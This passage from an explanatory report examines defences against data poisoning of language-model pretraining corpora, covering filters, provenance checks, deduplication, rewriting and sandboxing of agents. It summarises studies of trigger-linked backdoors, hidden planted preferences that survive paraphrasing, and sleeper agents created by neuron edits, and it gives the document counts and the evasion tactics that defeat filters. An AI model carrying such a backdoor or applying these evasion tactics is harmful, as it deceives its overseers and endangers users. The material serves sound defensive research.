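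| Kind of corruption | Main effect | Step most likely to catch it | Step likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | Slightly worse general performance, mostly because it displaces clean text | Quality filters | Searches for shared patterns |
| Trigger-linked | A backdoor that ordinary tests don't reveal | Searches for shared patterns, or rewriting if the trigger is a strange string | Quality filters and deduplication of whole documents |
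| Untriggered structured | False beliefs, planted preferences or broader misconduct | Provenance checks and limits on each source | Quality filters and rewriting |

Quality filters catch crude poison, such as the unreadable sequences in *Winter Soldier*. The entries for pattern searches and source limits are based more on how poison works than on tests, because few researchers have tried either on a language-model corpus.

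### How much poison a filter must catch

Suppose a planted behaviour needs T poisoned documents and P of them reach the filter. The filter prevents the backdoor only if fewer than T get through, so the share it catches must exceed

1 − T/P

Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. To let through fewer than that, a filter would have to catch more than 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents, or more than 99% of 25,000. Since 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor and nobody tested numbers between 100 and 250, a cautious developer would want to let through no more than 100. That means catching at least 96% of 2,500 or 99.6% of 25,000.

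False alarms are also a problem. In a corpus of one billion documents, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of good documents discards about ten million of them while looking for the 2,500 poisoned ones. Even if it catches every poisoned document, only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned.

Losing 1% of a corpus would matter little by itself, since the FineWeb pipeline already discards more than 90% of raw pages. But there would be too many flagged documents to check by hand. At one minute each, ten million documents would take one person about 80 working years. The false alarms would also be concentrated in unusual text that is already scarce in the corpus, such as code, technical manuals and writing about obscure subjects.

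Combining filters helps only if they make different mistakes. Two filters that each catch 90% of the poison would together catch 99% if their misses were independent, but would also raise about 20 million false alarms. In practice the misses would overlap, because the most natural-looking poison is hard for both to detect.

Even an imperfect filter makes an attack harder. If it catches 90% of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant ten times as many to get the same number through. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs 190,000 pages to plant 250 comments, and such a filter would raise that to 1.9 million.

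The assumption that matters most is the value of T, which depends on the payload, the behaviour that the attacker wants to plant.

| Documents the payload needs | Share to catch if 2,500 are present | Share to catch if 25,000 are present |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Over 90% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | Over 60% | Over 96% |
| 10,000 | None | Over 60% |
| 50,000 | None | None |

Hu and colleagues argue that filters would have to catch almost all the poison. This is true for a payload as easy to plant as gibberish. Their results suggest that filters could miss more of the poison when the payload is harder to plant, since 2,500 documents had little effect on an agent. But success rises gradually with the amount of poison, so a harder payload has no sharp threshold. Larger models may also need less poison than the small ones tested. A developer who doesn't know the payload therefore can't safely assume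 a high T.

Imperfect filters help more against false claims on familiar topics, which clean text also covers, than against backdoors whose trigger never occurs in clean text. If 1,000 documents state a false claim and 1,000 state the true one, an ideal predictor gives the false claim a probability of one half. A filter that catches 90% of the false documents reduces this to 100/1,100, or about 9%. For a trigger that never occurs in clean text, the same filter leaves the ideal prediction unchanged, unless too few poisoned documents remain for the model to learn from.

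### Tracing where text came from

Provenance, the record of where a document came from and who could have changed it, can reveal risks that the text does not. Graf and colleagues propose three ways to use it but tested none of them. Developers could separate comments from a page's main text, then drop the comments or filter them more strictly. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare successive crawls and flag pages with new user-submitted text.

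Dropping comments would remove little from most of the web, since few pages have a comment section. It would remove much more from discussion forums and question-and-answer sites, where users' posts are the main content. Comparing crawls would flag many lively but harmless discussions.

A stricter policy would admit only trusted sources. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, so this would exclude most of the text these corpora use. Trusted sources also contain errors. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from scientific papers, and a malicious edit can enter a snapshot of Wikipedia. Hu and colleagues suggest a milder alternative, giving anonymous text less weight, which lowers the expected number of poisoned documents without excluding whole parts of the web.

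Limiting how much each source contributes would work best against mass campaigns such as the Pravda network, where a limit per owner could sharply reduce the number of articles, though the developer would have to know which sites share an owner. Limits are weak against small amounts of poison. With a limit of 1,000 documents per site, a single site could supply all 250 poisoned documents. A limit of ten would force the attacker to use 25 sites, but would also remove most of the text from every large and useful site. Comments scattered across thousands of websites would stay below any practical limit.

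Integrity checks are the easiest measure to apply. The publisher of a data set computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and users compare it with the hash of the file they download. NIST's guide to attacks on AI (Vassilev et al., 2025) recommends this as a basic defence against hijacked domains. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as a resized image. Its main limit is that it detects only changes made after the snapshot, so a page that was already poisoned when the crawler fetched it will pass.

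Keeping an exact copy of the training data can also help developers trace a backdoor to its source. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. If someone discovers a trigger years later, a developer with the original corpus can search for it, find the documents responsible and check which other models were trained on them. Removing the backdoor may still require expensive retraining.

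### Searching for patterns, deduplicating and rewriting

Documents that share a trigger may look harmless one at a time but suspicious as a group, so a developer could search the corpus for a feature that is rare elsewhere and always leads to the same kind of continuation. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a related idea on collections of captioned images. It looks for patterns that many examples share and adjusts how much it removes without knowing the poisoning rate. It suppressed diverse attacks in tests covering 19 attack configurations and kept much more clean data than some competing defences. But it also flagged examples in collections that contained no poison, and *TraceGuard* cautions that a shared pattern is not necessarily malicious.

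Text would probably produce even more false alarms, because software licences, legal notices and product manuals contain rare phrases with predictable continuations. The search would also have to define "the same kind of continuation" carefully. Each document in the gibberish experiment had different random tokens after the trigger, so a search for identical text would find nothing. A search for sudden jumps in a model's loss might succeed.

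For the agent backdoors, the planted command may be easier to find than its trigger. The trigger, a company name in a file path, is too common to be suspicious, but the command always contained the same web address. An unfamiliar address that recurs across many unrelated documents would be worth checking, although addresses in popular installation commands also recur this way. This search would miss a planted command with no fixed wording.

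Deduplication is already standard, but its effect depends on what counts as a duplicate. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents did not affect how much of their poison survived, presumably because each planted comment was on a different page. Removing repeated passages would remove more of the poison. In the experiments on planted preferences, the training data repeated a limited set of exchanges many times, and passage-level deduplication would have left one copy of each. Attackers can respond by varying the wording. Hu and colleagues' declarations covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles, so few would have looked like copies.

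Rewriting works well against gibberish strings, but about two thirds of planted claims survive it. Even against gibberish, its value depends on the number of poisoned documents. At the 1.2% survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, about 30 of 2,500 poisoned documents would remain, too few for the backdoor in the 250-document experiment. About 300 of 25,000 would remain, which could be enough. Rewriting also requires running a language model on every page, and it gives no protection if the developer also trains on the original pages.

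Some poison can survive rewriting even when no sentence contains the planted claim. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model with a hidden preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, write short answers to ordinary instructions. They removed every answer in which filters detected the preference, but other models fine-tuned on the rest often picked it up. None of the 11 data defences they tested reliably prevented this, including one that paraphrased every answer and another that gave a language model a full description of the attack.

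This result is less alarming for pretraining than for fine-tuning. In the main experiments, all the training examples were poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues varied the mixture, success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. Using 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as using 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A huge clean corpus should therefore dilute this kind of poison, although it does not dilute a rare trigger.

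### What developers and governments recommend

Quality classifiers in published pipelines for open corpora are often trained to recognize proxies for good text, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. According to Graf and colleagues, developers did not design the filters in these pipelines specifically to detect planted text. Some developers do screen for particular sources of manipulation, as the TildeOpen team does with Russian state propaganda.

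Publishing a data pipeline lets outside researchers measure its weaknesses, but attackers could also use the open corpus's sources and filtering tools to refine their poison. Graf and colleagues raise this risk, though they achieved little when they tried it themselves. They also worry about languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily plant a large share of a model's training text about a subject.

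Researchers at Anthropic address the problem in two of the main poisoning studies. Souly and colleagues call for defences that still work when an attacker needs only a constant number of documents. Hu and colleagues state that developers cannot guarantee clean data and should treat the provenance of a corpus as part of an agent's security. These recommendations do not describe how Anthropic screens its own training data.

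Official guidance concentrates on the supply chain. In May 2025, cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from several countries issued joint advice on securing AI data. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the agencies advise organizations to require provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for all third-party data sets. They also advise screening for malicious and inaccurate material and making vendors verify the integrity of what they supply. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* adds that the agencies recommend cryptographic hashes and warn about expired domains and edits timed to be captured in a data set snapshot.

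This advice suits a company that buys a data set better than one that crawls the web. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says the advice is mainly for organizations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. A vendor's signature on a collection of web pages would show only who supplied it, not whether the text is trustworthy. According to the NIST guide, finding poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult".

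### The case against heavier filtering

Making quality filters stricter to catch more poison would remove a lot of useful text, and large models may not need the extra filtering. Mohri and colleagues also compared their unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. Filtering helped when computing power was limited. But with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough training, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version.

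The computing power needed for training on unfiltered text to overtake training on filtered text grows with the size of the corpus. For 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so filtering still makes sense for now. They also checked web documents related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics. Documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that refuted it by at least ten to one. This suggests that false claims are too rare on average to do much harm, but it doesn't rule out harm from a planted claim on a narrow subject.

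Mohri and colleagues measured loss and benchmark scores, neither of which would reveal a backdoor. Training on unfiltered text would probably make poisoning easier. Graf and colleagues' estimates imply that if comments were planted on randomly chosen pages, about 2.4% of them would reach the filters and 0.13% of them would get through. To get 250 comments into the corpus, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages with the filters but only about 10,000 without them. Most of this protection comes from discarding pages in general, not from recognizing poison. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the extra clean text in an unfiltered corpus would not offset the added poison.

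Lost diversity is a more immediate drawback of strict quality filtering. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filtering is most useful for removing bad data at scale, and that small collections of supposedly excellent text lack the variety that pretraining needs. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) finds that DCLM's quality classifier probably favours prose too strongly over code. The paper's best results came from combining the filtered web text with code selected for diversity. A developer who wants more security would therefore do better to separate user-submitted text and trace its sources than to raise the quality threshold for all data.

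Developers can filter a subject out of pretraining data when they know what to remove, but a secret trigger has no known subject to filter for. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models pretrained on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. Filtering in several stages generally did less damage to general knowledge than filtering in one, but it was slightly worse at keeping out the dangerous knowledge.

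Some bad text may make a model easier to control later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much abusive content. When these posts made up 10% of the data, the model's average toxicity score on one set of prompts rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. But steering the model's activations slightly away from toxicity reduced its score to 16, while the same steering reduced the score of the model trained only on clean text to 36. Preference training also worked better on the model trained with 4chan posts, which scored 27 afterward, compared with 39 for the clean-text model.

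The proposed explanation is that a model with more examples of toxic language represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less effect on other abilities. The benefit peaked at about 10% toxic data and then declined. This is a good reason not to remove all unpleasant text, but it doesn't extend to secret backdoors. Developers can measure toxicity and know they want less of it, but they don't know what behaviour a hidden trigger would cause, so they can't steer the model away from it.

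### Limiting the damage after training

Hu and colleagues consider control over an agent's actions a more practical defence than perfect data. Whatever the trigger looks like, their backdoor can do harm only if the agent runs the planted command. They suggest several safeguards:

- running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer;
- giving it only the permissions that its task requires;
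- allowing only approved commands, or asking a person to confirm risky ones;
- using a separate classifier to screen actions before they run.

A sandbox that blocks downloads from unapproved addresses would stop this attack even if no one knew the trigger. It would be less convenient, since agents often have good reasons to download software, and people who must approve every command may stop reading the commands. The NIST guide recommends the same general approach of treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that malicious output can do less harm.

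These controls don't cover harm that comes from the text itself. A sandbox won't correct false medical advice or a biased product recommendation, and a security hole in a program may do no damage until someone runs the program outside it. For such cases, developers still need to curate the data and test the model. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the finished model sometimes detected their attack, though less reliably when it depended on a trigger. They recommend combining audits with provenance records and checks on the data set as a whole.

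Further training on clean data may help too, since it gradually weakened one of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues note that this stage's effect on poison is unknown.

Even a clean pretraining corpus would not protect against attacks made after pretraining. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned post-training data or a compromised model checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run malicious code. An attacker with access to the weights may not need any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. Filtering training text could not catch such an edit, but Microsoft found that frontier AI agents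 could detect it by looking for anomalies in the weights.
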